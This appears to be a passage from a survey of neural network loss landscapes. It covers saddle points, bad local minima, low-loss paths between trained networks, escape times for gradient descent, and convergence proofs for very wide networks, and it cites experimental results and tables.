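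Extra neurons help only if training can shrink them to zero. Huang and colleagues also tested a method that keeps every weight vector at a fixed length. With a 17-neuron teacher and a 19-neuron student, the two extra neurons could not shrink, and even the best runs ended at a loss of about 0.355.

Leaky ReLU networks with a slope of 0.01 for negative inputs also had anti-aligned neurons at their bad minima. Networks that used the error function, an S-shaped curve, as their activation still had bad minima, but without anti-aligned neurons. This fits the explanation based on the even part of the ReLU, since the error function is odd and has no even part that would let a backward neuron partly match its target.

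Safran and Shamir conjectured that a sufficiently wide student might have no bad minima. The three-neuron teacher of Zimmermann and colleagues, described in the section on residual networks, shows that this does not hold for every teacher. But that teacher's three directions lie in one plane, so they cannot all be perpendicular to one another, and the example does not settle the conjecture for the perpendicular teachers in Safran and Shamir's theorem.

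## Experiments on trained networks

The experiments on Gaussian data used at most 100 neurons and a loss with an exact formula. An image classifier has hundreds of thousands or millions of weights, and its loss has no such formula, so researchers can only sample its landscape. They have searched for critical points, computed the loss along lines and planes, connected trained networks with curves, and started training from unusual weights.

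### The saddle-point hypothesis

Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014), in *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization*, proposed that saddle points slow training and that bad local minima hardly matter. Their argument starts from random functions. At a local minimum, no Hessian eigenvalue can be negative. If the sign of each eigenvalue were an independent coin toss, the probability that all 100 eigenvalues are positive at a critical point of a function of 100 variables would be about 10⁻³⁰. The eigenvalues of a random matrix are not independent, but the probability still shrinks at least exponentially with the number of variables.

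In 2007 the physicists Bray and Dean worked out that, for random Gaussian functions, the share of negative Hessian eigenvalues at a critical point increases with the function's value there. Critical points far above the global minimum are therefore almost all saddles, and the local minima are close to the global minimum in value. The spin-glass model of Choromanska and colleagues has the same structure.

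Dauphin and colleagues tested whether neural networks follow this pattern, using small networks and versions of MNIST and CIFAR10 shrunk to 10 × 10 pixels. They searched for critical points with Newton's method, which approximates the loss by a quadratic function and jumps to the point where that function's gradient is zero, so it converges to saddles as readily as to minima. On MNIST they ran 200 searches, half from points near the course of earlier training runs and half from random weights. On CIFAR10 they started from 100 networks trained for between 10 and 300 epochs. On both datasets, the loss at the critical points rose with the share of negative Hessian eigenvalues, along a fairly narrow curve. Many eigenvalues were close to zero, which suggests plateaus around the saddles.

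They also designed an optimiser that leaves saddles quickly. Newton's method divides the gradient along each eigenvector of the Hessian by the corresponding eigenvalue, so a negative eigenvalue reverses the step and sends the search back towards the saddle. The new method divides by the eigenvalue's absolute value instead, which keeps the step pointing downhill. On an autoencoder with seven hidden layers, stochastic gradient descent stalled at a mean squared error of 1.0, and the new method then reduced the error to 0.57, below the previous best of 0.69. So a stalled run has not necessarily reached a local minimum. The experiment doesn't show that a saddle caused the stall, though, because the same rescaling also speeds up descent along a long, narrow valley.

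### Searches that stop at the wrong places

Newton's method and its relatives are reliable only where the Hessian has no zero eigenvalues, and the Hessians of neural networks usually have many. Frye, Simon and colleagues (2020), in *Critical Point-Finding Methods Reveal Gradient-Flat Regions of Deep Network Losses*, showed what goes wrong. The function

f(x) = x⁴/4 − 3x² + 9x

has the slope x³ − 6x + 9, which is zero only at x = −3. But the slope also has a local minimum of about 3.34 at x = √2, where the second derivative is zero. A search that starts at x = 2 and tries to reduce the slope ends there, at a point that is not critical at all. Frye and colleagues use a two-dimensional version of this function and call such points gradient-flat, because the loss is nearly a straight line along the gradient.

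They first tried a modern Newton method on a linear autoencoder, whose critical points are known from theory. The method found these points as long as they kept only results with a squared gradient norm below 10⁻¹⁰. With a cut-off of 10⁻², the measured relation between loss and negative eigenvalues was badly wrong.

Frye and colleagues then studied a non-linear autoencoder with hidden layers of 8 and 16 neurons, trained on 10,000 MNIST images shrunk to 4 × 4 pixels. Of 100 searches, 14 ended below the cut-off and so probably at critical points, 28 ended in gradient-flat regions, and 58 ended in neither. When they plotted the flattest point of each search, they got the same rising curve as Dauphin and colleagues, although most of these points were not critical. The probable critical points did not follow the curve. They had the same loss as a network whose weights are all zero, and only a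 small share of their Hessian eigenvalues were negative.

Dauphin and colleagues did not report how small the gradient had to be for them to count a point as critical, so their experiment gives little support to the hypothesis. Frye and colleagues did not refute the hypothesis, but its theoretical basis remains an analogy with random functions.

In a third network the search did find a bad local minimum. The network had 1,160 weights, enough to fit its 50 randomly labelled images, and was trained with weight decay. The minimum has a loss of ln 2 (0.693), the same as a two-class network that always outputs zero. It is probably the origin, because this network has three weight matrices and no offsets. Weight decay makes the origin a strict local minimum in such a network for the same reason as in the linear network with loss (uvw − 1)².

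### Straight lines

Goodfellow and colleagues measured the loss along the straight line between a network's initial weights θᵢ and its final trained weights θ_f, rather than searching for critical points. They computed the loss at (1 − α)θᵢ + αθ_f for α between 0 and 1. They did this for seven models, including fully connected networks with three activation functions, a convolutional network, and a recurrent network that predicts text. In most of them, the loss fell smoothly from θᵢ to θ_f.

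There were two exceptions. The convolutional network, trained on CIFAR10, had a low barrier near the start. A generative model had a second local minimum on the line, with high loss, but training had gone around it. The line test can therefore detect obstacles that training never meets, and it can also miss obstacles off the line. A search could not use the line either, because its direction is known only after training has succeeded.

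Frankle repeated the test with 100 points on each line, measuring loss on test images. For two CIFAR10 classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-20, the loss stayed near its initial value along most of the line. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, it stayed there until the very end. Lines that started slightly later in training crossed barriers, though training itself reached the final weights by a curved path. The barriers appeared from about step 16 of 62,560 for VGG-16 and ResNet-20, and from about step 256 of 112,590 for ResNet-50. Lines starting after about step 2,000 for ResNet-20 and step 50,000 for ResNet-50 had no barriers.

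### Two-dimensional pictures

Li, Xu and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets*, plotted the loss around a trained network along two random directions, which shows more of the landscape than a plot along one line. The scale of these directions matters because a ReLU network can compute the same function with small or large weights, and a step of fixed length changes that function much more when the weights are small. They therefore rescaled each filter in the random directions to match the norm of the corresponding filter in the network.

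"Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets" (Li et al., 2018) compares residual networks with 20, 56 and 110 layers, trained on CIFAR10, with the same networks without skip connections. The landscapes of the two 20-layer networks looked similar, with a wide convex region around the minimum. Without skip connections, the 56-layer and 110-layer landscapes were rugged, and in large areas the gradient did not point towards the minimum. With skip connections, the 110-layer landscape looked much like the 20-layer one. The landscape of a 56-layer network without skip connections also looked smoother with two, four or eight times as many filters per layer.

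The pictures also suggest why the starting weights matter. The smooth region of a well-behaved network extends up to a loss of 4 or more. A typical random start has a loss below 2.5, so training probably begins inside that region. In the deep networks without skip connections, the smooth region is shallower, and training may start outside it. A 156-layer network without skip connections did not train.

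However, a random slice can hide downward curvature, because its curvature is a weighted average of the curvatures in all directions. Suppose a critical point has a million directions, of which 999,999 curve upwards with strength 1 and one curves downwards with strength 1,000. The average is still about 0.999, so nearly every random slice shows a bowl, although the point is a saddle. A non-convex slice shows that the landscape is non-convex, but a non-convex landscape can still have convex slices.

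Li, Xu and colleagues checked for hidden negative curvature by computing the largest and smallest Hessian eigenvalues across each slice. In the convex-looking regions, the negative eigenvalues were tiny compared with the positive ones. This check covers only points on the slice, and a slice centred on one good minimum leaves out almost all of weight space. A plane spanned by two random directions also captures almost none of the movement during training, because in a million dimensions the cosine of the angle between two random directions is typically about 0.0008.

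Later visualizations also show mostly smooth landscapes. *On the loss landscape of a class of deep neural networks* plots the loss of a small network on 1,024 MNIST images before and after adding skip connections to the output, which smoothed the area around a small sub-optimal region. In *Visualizing the Loss Landscapes of Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, Rowan and Murphy-Blanchard (2026) studied networks that learn to satisfy a differential equation instead of fitting labelled data. The landscapes of these networks also looked smooth and convex near the solution.

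### Low-loss curves between trained networks

Two solutions can lie in the same valley even when the loss rises along the straight line between them. For example, the two-weight network with loss (vw − 1)² has zero loss at (2, ½) and (½, 2), but a loss of 0.32 halfway between them, at (1.25, 1.25). The curve vw = 1 joins the two points, and the loss is zero all along it.

In 2018 two groups independently found low-loss curves connecting separately trained large networks. Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018), in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, trained two networks from different random starts and fixed their weights as the ends of a path with one bend, either two straight segments or a smooth Bézier curve. The position of the bend is a full set of weights, so they could train it like a network. At each step they picked a random point on the path, computed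 the gradient of the loss there, and moved the bend to reduce that loss.

The table gives the highest training loss on each path, including the weight penalty. "Endpoints" is the higher loss of the two trained networks.

| Network | Data | Endpoints | Straight line | Bézier curve | Two segments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | MNIST | 0.018 | 0.657 | 0.024 | 0.029 |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR10 | 0.040 | 2.569 | 0.040 | 0.045 |
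| ResNet-158 | CIFAR10 | 0.015 | 2.613 | 0.022 | 0.047 |
| Wide ResNet | CIFAR10 | 0.035 | 2.203 | 0.038 | 0.037 |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR100 | 0.141 | 4.941 | 0.141 | 0.200 |
| ResNet-164 | CIFAR100 | 0.080 | 5.530 | 0.098 | 0.109 |

Halfway along the straight line between two trained VGG-16 networks, the network misclassified 90% of the CIFAR10 test images, no better than guessing. Networks along the curves connecting the two did about as well as the trained networks. The curves pass through networks that make different predictions, unlike the trivial paths in ReLU networks, which only rescale the weights. For ResNet-164, averaging the predictions of the networks at one end of the curve and 40% of the way along it reduced the test error as much as averaging those of the networks at the two ends.

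Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018), in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, used a method from chemistry that finds the lowest-energy route between two states of a molecule. It places a chain of points between two trained networks and moves each point downhill, but only at right angles to the chain, so that the points do not slide to the ends. Where the loss between neighbouring points is too high, it adds more points. They applied it to ten minima for each of several convolutional, residual and densely connected networks on CIFAR10 and CIFAR100, and found paths between them along which the training loss hardly rose and the test error rose slightly.

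Draxler and colleagues' method can get stuck on a poor path, so the highest loss along the path it finds is only an upper bound on the true barrier. But if it finds good paths from trained network A to B and from B to C, these together join A to C. Draxler and colleagues conjectured that the low-loss weight settings form a single connected region. But their paths, like Freeman and Bruna's, join only weight settings that training had already reached.

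### Transformers and other recent networks

Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2025), in *Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity*, found that the earlier methods do not join networks reliably and that researchers had tested them on few architectures. Their method works on newer image classifiers, including EfficientNet, RegNet and a compact transformer, and can join networks trained with different settings.

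*Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) reports paths between networks that had learned to add numbers modulo 97. Along these paths, the loss stayed below 0.0015 and the accuracy above 99.85%, with little variation over ten repetitions. The paper conjectures that the region with a loss below 0.0015 is connected.

For language models, whether a simple low-loss path joins two trained networks depends on the optimiser. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) trained small transformers on about 983 million tokens (pieces of text) each. Before joining two models, it removed differences that do not affect the output, such as the scale of some weights. The loss still rose along the straight line between them, but a path with one bend greatly reduced this barrier when the same optimiser had trained both models. The paper also constructs a case in which two optimisers, AdamW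 and Muon, provably end in separate parts of the zero-loss set, with a barrier between them. The barrier does not create a bad valley, because both parts have zero loss.

Straight paths without a barrier do exist between some networks. According to *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026), they usually require the two networks to share the early part of their training, or the neurons of one network to be renumbered first to match the other's.

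### Bad minima reached on purpose

All these experiments began with networks that had trained well. Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2019), in *Truth or Backpropaganda?*, looked for bad minima in realistic networks by changing the initial weights. They extended the hand-built construction that keeps every neuron active on every example, so that a deep ReLU network inherits the local minima of a linear classifier. They trained a linear classifier on CIFAR10, copied it into a fully connected network in this way, and continued training. In other runs they changed only the offsets, either adding 20 to each or drawing them from a wide range.

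| Network and data | Initial weights | Training loss at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, CIFAR10 | usual | 0.0061 |
| | copy of the linear classifier | 1.5699 |
| | offsets raised by 20 | 2.3301 |
| | random offsets from −50 to 50 | 2.3153 |
| | random offsets from −10 to 10, no momentum | 0.2198 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR10 | usual | 0.00014 |
| | offsets raised by 20 | 2.3066 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR100 | usual | 0.00030 |
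| | offsets raised by 20 | 4.6052 |

A classifier that gives every class equal probability has a loss of ln 10, or 2.3026, with ten classes and ln 100, or 4.6052, with 100 classes. The networks with raised offsets therefore learned nothing.

The evidence for a true local minimum is strongest for the copied classifier. At the end of training, all its neurons were still active on the whole training set, and the smallest Hessian eigenvalue was positive, at about 0.016. The gradient was small but not zero, so the run had not fully converged. For the residual networks, Goldblum and colleagues report only the loss and the gradient norm, which are not enough to distinguish a minimum from a flat saddle. A ResNet-18 started with all weights at zero also stayed at a loss of 2.3026, and in a deep linear network without weight decay the all-zero point is a saddle.

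Goldblum and colleagues concluded that bad minima are less rare than people believed, and that practitioners avoid them because they have refined initial weights and stochastic optimisers over many years. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) measured how random noise in training helps a network escape a local minimum. The network it studied has a local minimum where one singular value is zero and a global minimum where it is positive, and the lowest path between them has a barrier of about 0.003. With a batch size of 64, the time training took to escape grew exponentially with one over the learning rate, because a smaller learning rate means less noise.

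### Comparison with the theorems

The curves between trained networks agree with the theorems that very wide networks have connected sublevel sets, but those theorems do not cover the networks in the table, because Nguyen's proof excludes the ReLU and Freeman and Bruna's applies to networks with one hidden layer. The effect of width is also consistent with the theorems. When Garipov and colleagues widened the fully connected layers of a small classifier, the highest loss on the curve moved closer to the loss at its ends. Draxler and colleagues cite earlier work that found high barriers in a network with three hidden neurons and none after adding more.

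None of the theorems predicts that a path needs only one bend. The paths in the proofs have many parts and often change one neuron at a time. Yunis (2026) concludes in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* that the common theoretical explanations do not account for these paths. The pictures of residual networks' loss landscapes resemble the region without bad critical points that Hardt and Ma found near the identity, but their theorem covers only linear networks. No theorem in the earlier sections explains why the landscapes of networks without skip connections become rugged somewhere between 20 and 56 layers.

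The bad minima of the fully connected network match what the constructions predict. Low training loss cannot rule them out, because the loss reached depends on where training starts. If 100 random starts all end at low loss, we can be 95% confident that fewer than 3% of such starts fail, but we learn nothing about weights that such starts rarely or never reach.

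## What a good landscape guarantees for gradient descent

If every local minimum is global, gradient descent that converges to a local minimum has found weights with the lowest possible loss. For training to succeed, gradient descent must also converge, avoid ending at a saddle point, and take a practical number of steps. General results on non-convex functions settle these questions for some landscapes, but neural networks often don't meet their conditions. After 2018, many researchers therefore began studying the path that training takes.

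### Strict saddles repel the search

Gradient descent on x² − y² with step size ¼ halves x and multiplies y by 1.5 at every step. Only starts with y exactly zero converge to the saddle at the origin, so a random start has probability zero of doing so. Lee and colleagues proved that a random start also has probability zero of converging to any given strict saddle of a twice continuously differentiable function, provided the gradient changes at most L times as fast as the weights and the step size is below 1/L.

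The proof starts with a small neighbourhood of the saddle. By the stable manifold theorem, a result about dynamical systems, the points from which gradient descent never leaves this neighbourhood lie on a surface that has fewer dimensions than the weight space and therefore zero volume. Any run that converges to the saddle must reach this surface after some number of steps. A step size below 1/L makes each step reversible, with a smooth inverse, so the points that reach the surface in one step also have zero volume. The same holds for any number of steps.

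Two of the theorem's conditions can fail for neural networks. The theorem covers all saddles at once only if there are countably many, but the saddles of linear networks usually form continuous families. Bartlett and colleagues also note that the smoothness condition fails for deep linear networks, because their gradient can change arbitrarily fast when the weights are large. *Gradient Descent Only Converges to Minimizers* (2016) extended the theorem to saddles that are not isolated and to functions without a single smoothness constant L.

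*Convergence of gradient descent for learning linear neural networks* (2021) applied the argument to linear networks of any depth. With suitable step sizes, gradient descent from almost every starting point reaches weights whose product has the lowest loss among matrices of some rank k. The argument does not guarantee that k is the largest rank the network allows, because in deep networks some critical points of lower rank have no negative curvature.

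### How long the escape takes

Gradient descent can take a very long time to escape a saddle point even when its probability of getting stuck there is zero. On x² − y², it needs 35 steps to reach y = 1 when it starts at y = 10⁻⁶, and 568 when it starts at y = 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Random noise shortens the delay because it quickly moves the search a reasonable distance from the line y = 0.

In *Escaping From Saddle Points*, Ge, Huang and colleagues (2015) proved that stochastic gradient descent with a little noise added at every step comes close to a local minimum in a polynomial number of steps. Their theorem assumes that every point has a sizeable gradient, a clearly negative Hessian eigenvalue, or a nearby local minimum around which the function curves upwards in all directions. Even (vw − 1)² does not satisfy this assumption, because its minima form a curve along which the function is constant.

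*How to Escape Saddle Points Efficiently* (Jin, Ge and colleagues, 2017) dropped that condition and added noise only when the gradient was small. The method finds a point with gradient at most ε and almost no negative curvature in about 1/ε² steps, times the fourth power of a logarithm that contains the number of weights. Going from 1,000 weights to a million multiplies this bound by at most 16, if the smoothness of the function stays the same. It would multiply the earlier bound by at least 10¹², because that bound grew at least with the fourth power of the number of weights. The improvement comes from a proof that the points from which gradient descent gets stuck near a saddle form a thin band, which a random push almost always misses. *On Nonconvex Optimization for Machine Learning* (2019) also covers noisy gradients, with about 1/ε⁴ steps.

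Plain gradient descent is not guaranteed to come near a local minimum in a polynomial number of steps. *Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points* (Du, Lee and colleagues, 2017) constructs a smooth function of d variables on which gradient descent passes d strict saddles in turn. From a random start in a cube, it needs a number of steps exponential in d to come near a local minimum, while the method of Jin and colleagues needs only polynomially many.

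The delays multiply because gradient descent gets closer to later saddles while it is still escaping earlier ones. Suppose one variable grows by a factor of 1.5 per step at each saddle, while the variables needed to leave later saddles halve. If the first saddle takes t steps, the second variable shrinks by a factor of 2ᵗ and needs about 1.7t steps to recover. By then the third has been shrinking for 2.7t steps. Each further saddle multiplies the total time by 2.7, so ten saddles take about 7,900 times as long as one. Noise restores the shrunken variables to a fixed size at each saddle, so the delays add instead of multiplying.

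### Flat saddles, drifting weights and depth

Even the probability-zero result can fail at a critical point without negative curvature. The function x³ has a critical point at 0 that is neither a minimum nor a maximum. Gradient descent from any small positive x converges to 0, although the function is lower at every negative x.

The flat saddle of (uvw − 1)² is less harmful. Very small steps keep u² − v² and u² − w² constant, so only starts where all three weights have the same size can reach the origin. Gradient descent can still be slow near it. If all the weights start at 0.01 and the step size is 0.01, getting clear of the origin takes about 230 steps with two weights, 5,000 with three and 250,000 with four. For general functions, getting past flat saddles can be intractable. Furman and colleagues cite a 2016 proof that finding a point that is a minimum up to fourth order can be NP-hard.

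The same constants keep the weights of this network from drifting to infinity. Its loss falls towards 1 along a path on which v grows without limit while u and w shrink, but gradient descent with very small steps cannot follow that path because doing so would change u² − v². Networks in general have no such guarantee. The theorem of Lee and colleagues applies only to runs that converge, and the weights of the added exponential neuron discussed earlier can go to infinity.

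Depth can slow training even when the search starts far from any saddle. Shamir (2018), in *Exponential Convergence Time of Gradient Descent for One-Dimensional Deep Linear Neural Networks*, studied losses such as

½(w₁w₂···w_k + 1)²,

which belongs to a linear network with k layers of one neuron and a desired output of −1. All its local minima are global. Yet from a standard random start, gradient descent needs a number of steps exponential in k, except with exponentially small probability. The slope for one weight contains the product of all the others. With 50 layers and weights drawn from a standard normal distribution, that product is typically around 3 × 10⁻¹⁴.

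Starting every weight close to 1 does not help. The product must pass through zero to get from about 1 to −1. All the weights shrink together, and once they are below 1, their product becomes very small, and so does the gradient. Eventually one weight turns negative, the others grow again, and training succeeds. Shamir also proved that exponentially many steps are enough, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent.

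Wider layers can avoid exponential training time, depending on the starting point. Shamir trained linear networks of 25 × 25 matrices with up to eight layers towards the matrix −I, allowing up to a billion steps. Training time still grew exponentially with depth from a standard random start and from a start very close to the identity, but not when the random deviations from the identity were larger. Unlike a single number moving from 1 to −1, a matrix can change from I to −I without passing through zero. In additional experiments with other losses, exponential times were not particularly common.

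### Hard targets in a benign landscape

A September 2026 paper by Furman and colleagues on tree tensor networks combines a landscape result with a proof that training can be slow. Each node of a tree applies a map to the vectors from its branches, and the map is linear in each vector separately. If the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) represent the bits 0 and 1, a node can compute any logic gate on two bits, and a tree of n − 1 nodes can compute the parity of n bits.

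By the landscape theorem from the first section, a local minimum is global if its weights are the smallest that produce the same output. If gradient descent starts at such weights and takes very small steps, the weights keep this property. Furman and colleagues checked their main landscape theorems in Lean.

The hardness result concerns learning the parity of an unknown subset of the input bits. The parities of two different subsets agree on exactly half of all inputs, so they are uncorrelated. A gradient method gets its information about the target from averages over the inputs, and an average that gives information about one parity gives almost none about the others. With 32 bits there are about 4.3 billion candidates. Michael Kearns proved that no method that relies on such averages can learn the whole class of parities in polynomially many steps.

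The two results are compatible because the first describes where training can stop and the second how long it takes. The delay may come from the flat saddle described in the first section, where every entry of every node is ½ and the network outputs ½ for every input. Knowing only some of the bits does not help to guess the parity of all of them, so the loss cannot improve until the root, which produces the output, and all n/2 nodes that read the inputs have changed. This requires at least n/2 + 1 simultaneous changes, which is why the loss falls so slowly near the saddle. Furman and colleagues have not proved that training passes close to the saddle.

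The hardness result also applies to ReLU networks whose width is proportional to the number of bits, since they can represent parities. So no landscape theorem can guarantee fast training on every target a network can represent. Furman and colleagues conclude that practical targets must have some property that the worst cases lack.

### Wide networks that miss the bad minima

Training can also succeed in a landscape with bad minima. One example is a network that sums the outputs of k ReLU neurons and is trained on a single data point with the loss (1 − Σ vᵢ·max(0, wᵢ))². At any width, every point where all the wᵢ are negative is a bad local minimum. With very small steps, training fails only if every neuron starts either inactive or bound to become inactive. Each neuron does so with probability 5/8, so the chance of failure is (5/8)ᵏ, which is 0.9% with ten neurons and about one in 12,000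 with twenty.

Sun and colleagues distinguish between proofs that gradient descent escapes every bad point and proofs that it avoids bad regions from most starting points. They consider the second kind more promising for neural networks. The main examples are proofs from 2018 and 2019 about extremely wide networks. These proofs extend the full-rank argument from one point to the whole path of training.

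Let u be the vector of the network's outputs on the n training examples, y the desired outputs, and G the matrix of derivatives from the full-rank argument. For the loss ½‖u − y‖² and very small steps,

du/dt = K(y − u), with K = GᵀG.

The matrix K is the neural tangent kernel. If its smallest eigenvalue stays above a fixed positive number during training, the errors shrink exponentially to zero, so gradient descent cannot stop at a bad minimum. Du, Póczos and colleagues (2018) proved this in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks* for one hidden layer of m ReLU neurons, with the output divided by √m.

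1. At a random start, K is close to a fixed matrix that depends only on the inputs. Its smallest eigenvalue λ₀ is positive if no two inputs are parallel.
2. Many neurons share the work of correcting the outputs, so each has to move only a distance of order 1/√m.
3. K depends on the weights only through which neurons are active on which examples. When the weights move so little, few neurons switch on or off.
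4. The smallest eigenvalue of K therefore stays above λ₀/2. The errors then shrink fast enough to keep the weights near their start, as step 2 requires.

The condition on parallel inputs is necessary in general, because a ReLU network without offsets always outputs twice as much for 2x as for x. Nearly parallel inputs make λ₀ small. For two inputs of length 1, λ₀ is 0.5 if they are perpendicular and 0.035 if the angle between them is 10 degrees. The required width is proportional to n⁶/λ₀⁴, so reducing the angle from 90 to 10 degrees increases the width about 40,000-fold.

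Several papers extended the result to deep networks. *Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima of Deep Neural Networks* (Du, Lee and colleagues, 2018) covers smooth activation functions. The required width grows exponentially with the number of layers H for ordinary networks, but only as H² for residual networks. *A Convergence Theory for Deep Learning via Over-Parameterization* (2018) covers ReLU networks and stochastic gradient descent. *Stronger Convergence Results for Deep Residual Networks* (2019) lowers the required width to a multiple of n for residual networks with smooth activations. *A Convergence Theory Towards Practical Over-parameterized Deep Neural Networks* (Noy, Xu and colleagues, 2021) lowers it to n²H for ReLU networks.

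The last column of the table evaluates these expressions for 50,000 examples, the size of the CIFAR10 training set, and for ten layers where they depend on depth. It leaves out constants, logarithms and factors that depend on the data, so it shows only how the bounds grow.

| Proof | Network | Width grows with | 50,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues, one hidden layer | ReLU | n⁶ | 1.6 × 10²⁸ |
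| Du and colleagues, deep networks | residual, smooth activation | n⁴H² | 6 × 10²⁰ |
| *A Convergence Theory for Deep Learning via Over-Parameterization* | ReLU | n³⁰H³⁰ | 9 × 10¹⁷⁰ |
| *Stronger Convergence Results for Deep Residual Networks* | residual, smooth activation | n | 50,000 |
| Noy and colleagues | ReLU | n²H | 2.5 × 10¹⁰ |

Most of these widths are far larger than those of any real network. The linear bound is the exception, but it still requires about as many neurons in each layer as there are training examples, and it applies only to smooth residual networks.

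The proofs also describe training in which the weights hardly move, so the network behaves like its linear approximation around the starting point. Practical networks may not train this way, and Sun and colleagues cite experiments in which such approximations trained differently from them. The proofs are consistent with the hardness of parity because they only guarantee a fit to the training examples, and a network can fit a sample of a parity function without predicting its value on other inputs.

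### Infinitely many neurons

Mean-field theory, another group of results from 2018, covers training in which the neurons move a long way. It treats a network with one hidden layer as an average over its neurons, and as the width goes to infinity, the set of neurons becomes a probability distribution. The output is linear in this distribution, so a loss that is convex in the output is also convex in the distribution. Training changes the distribution according to a partial differential equation, and under certain conditions the distribution converges to a global minimum.

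These results do not show how many neurons are enough. Du and colleagues note in their paper on deep networks that the required number may be exponential. *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape* also criticizes the theory for not covering finite widths, and its simulations show an effect that an infinite-width limit cannot describe. With 17 teacher neurons, training often became trapped in bad minima when the trained network had the same width, but with two extra neurons the final losses clustered near zero.

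### From landscapes to training paths

In their 2018 paper on networks with one hidden layer, Du and colleagues gave a practical reason to follow a network's outputs during training instead of analysing its local minima. Soudry and Carmon had shown that differentiable local minima have zero loss under their conditions, but it is hard to prove that gradient descent on a ReLU network ends at a differentiable point. Following the outputs avoids the need for that proof. Two years later, Sun and colleagues wrote that no convergence proof yet covered ordinary gradient descent on networks of any depth and moderate width under mild assumptions on the data.

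Current work often studies landscapes together with the paths training takes through them. *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape* treats bad minima as fixed points of the equations that describe training and calculates which of them attract gradient descent. Other researchers study how training moves from one saddle to the next.

The loss falls in two stages when a linear network with two hidden neurons trains on the two examples from the section on linear networks. If the two components of the target start independently with weights of 0.001, the loss stays near 5 until time 1.8, where time is the number of steps multiplied by the step size. It then drops to about 1 as the network learns the larger component, and reaches zero after about time 3.5. The smaller component grows throughout the first delay, so the delays do not multiply as they do in the 2017 construction of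 Du and colleagues.

In non-linear networks, the components need not be independent in this way. Furman and colleagues describe research that links a target's difficulty to the saddles that training must pass, but so far only for particular families of targets. They hope to solve exactly how training proceeds in tree tensor networks, as researchers have done for linear networks.
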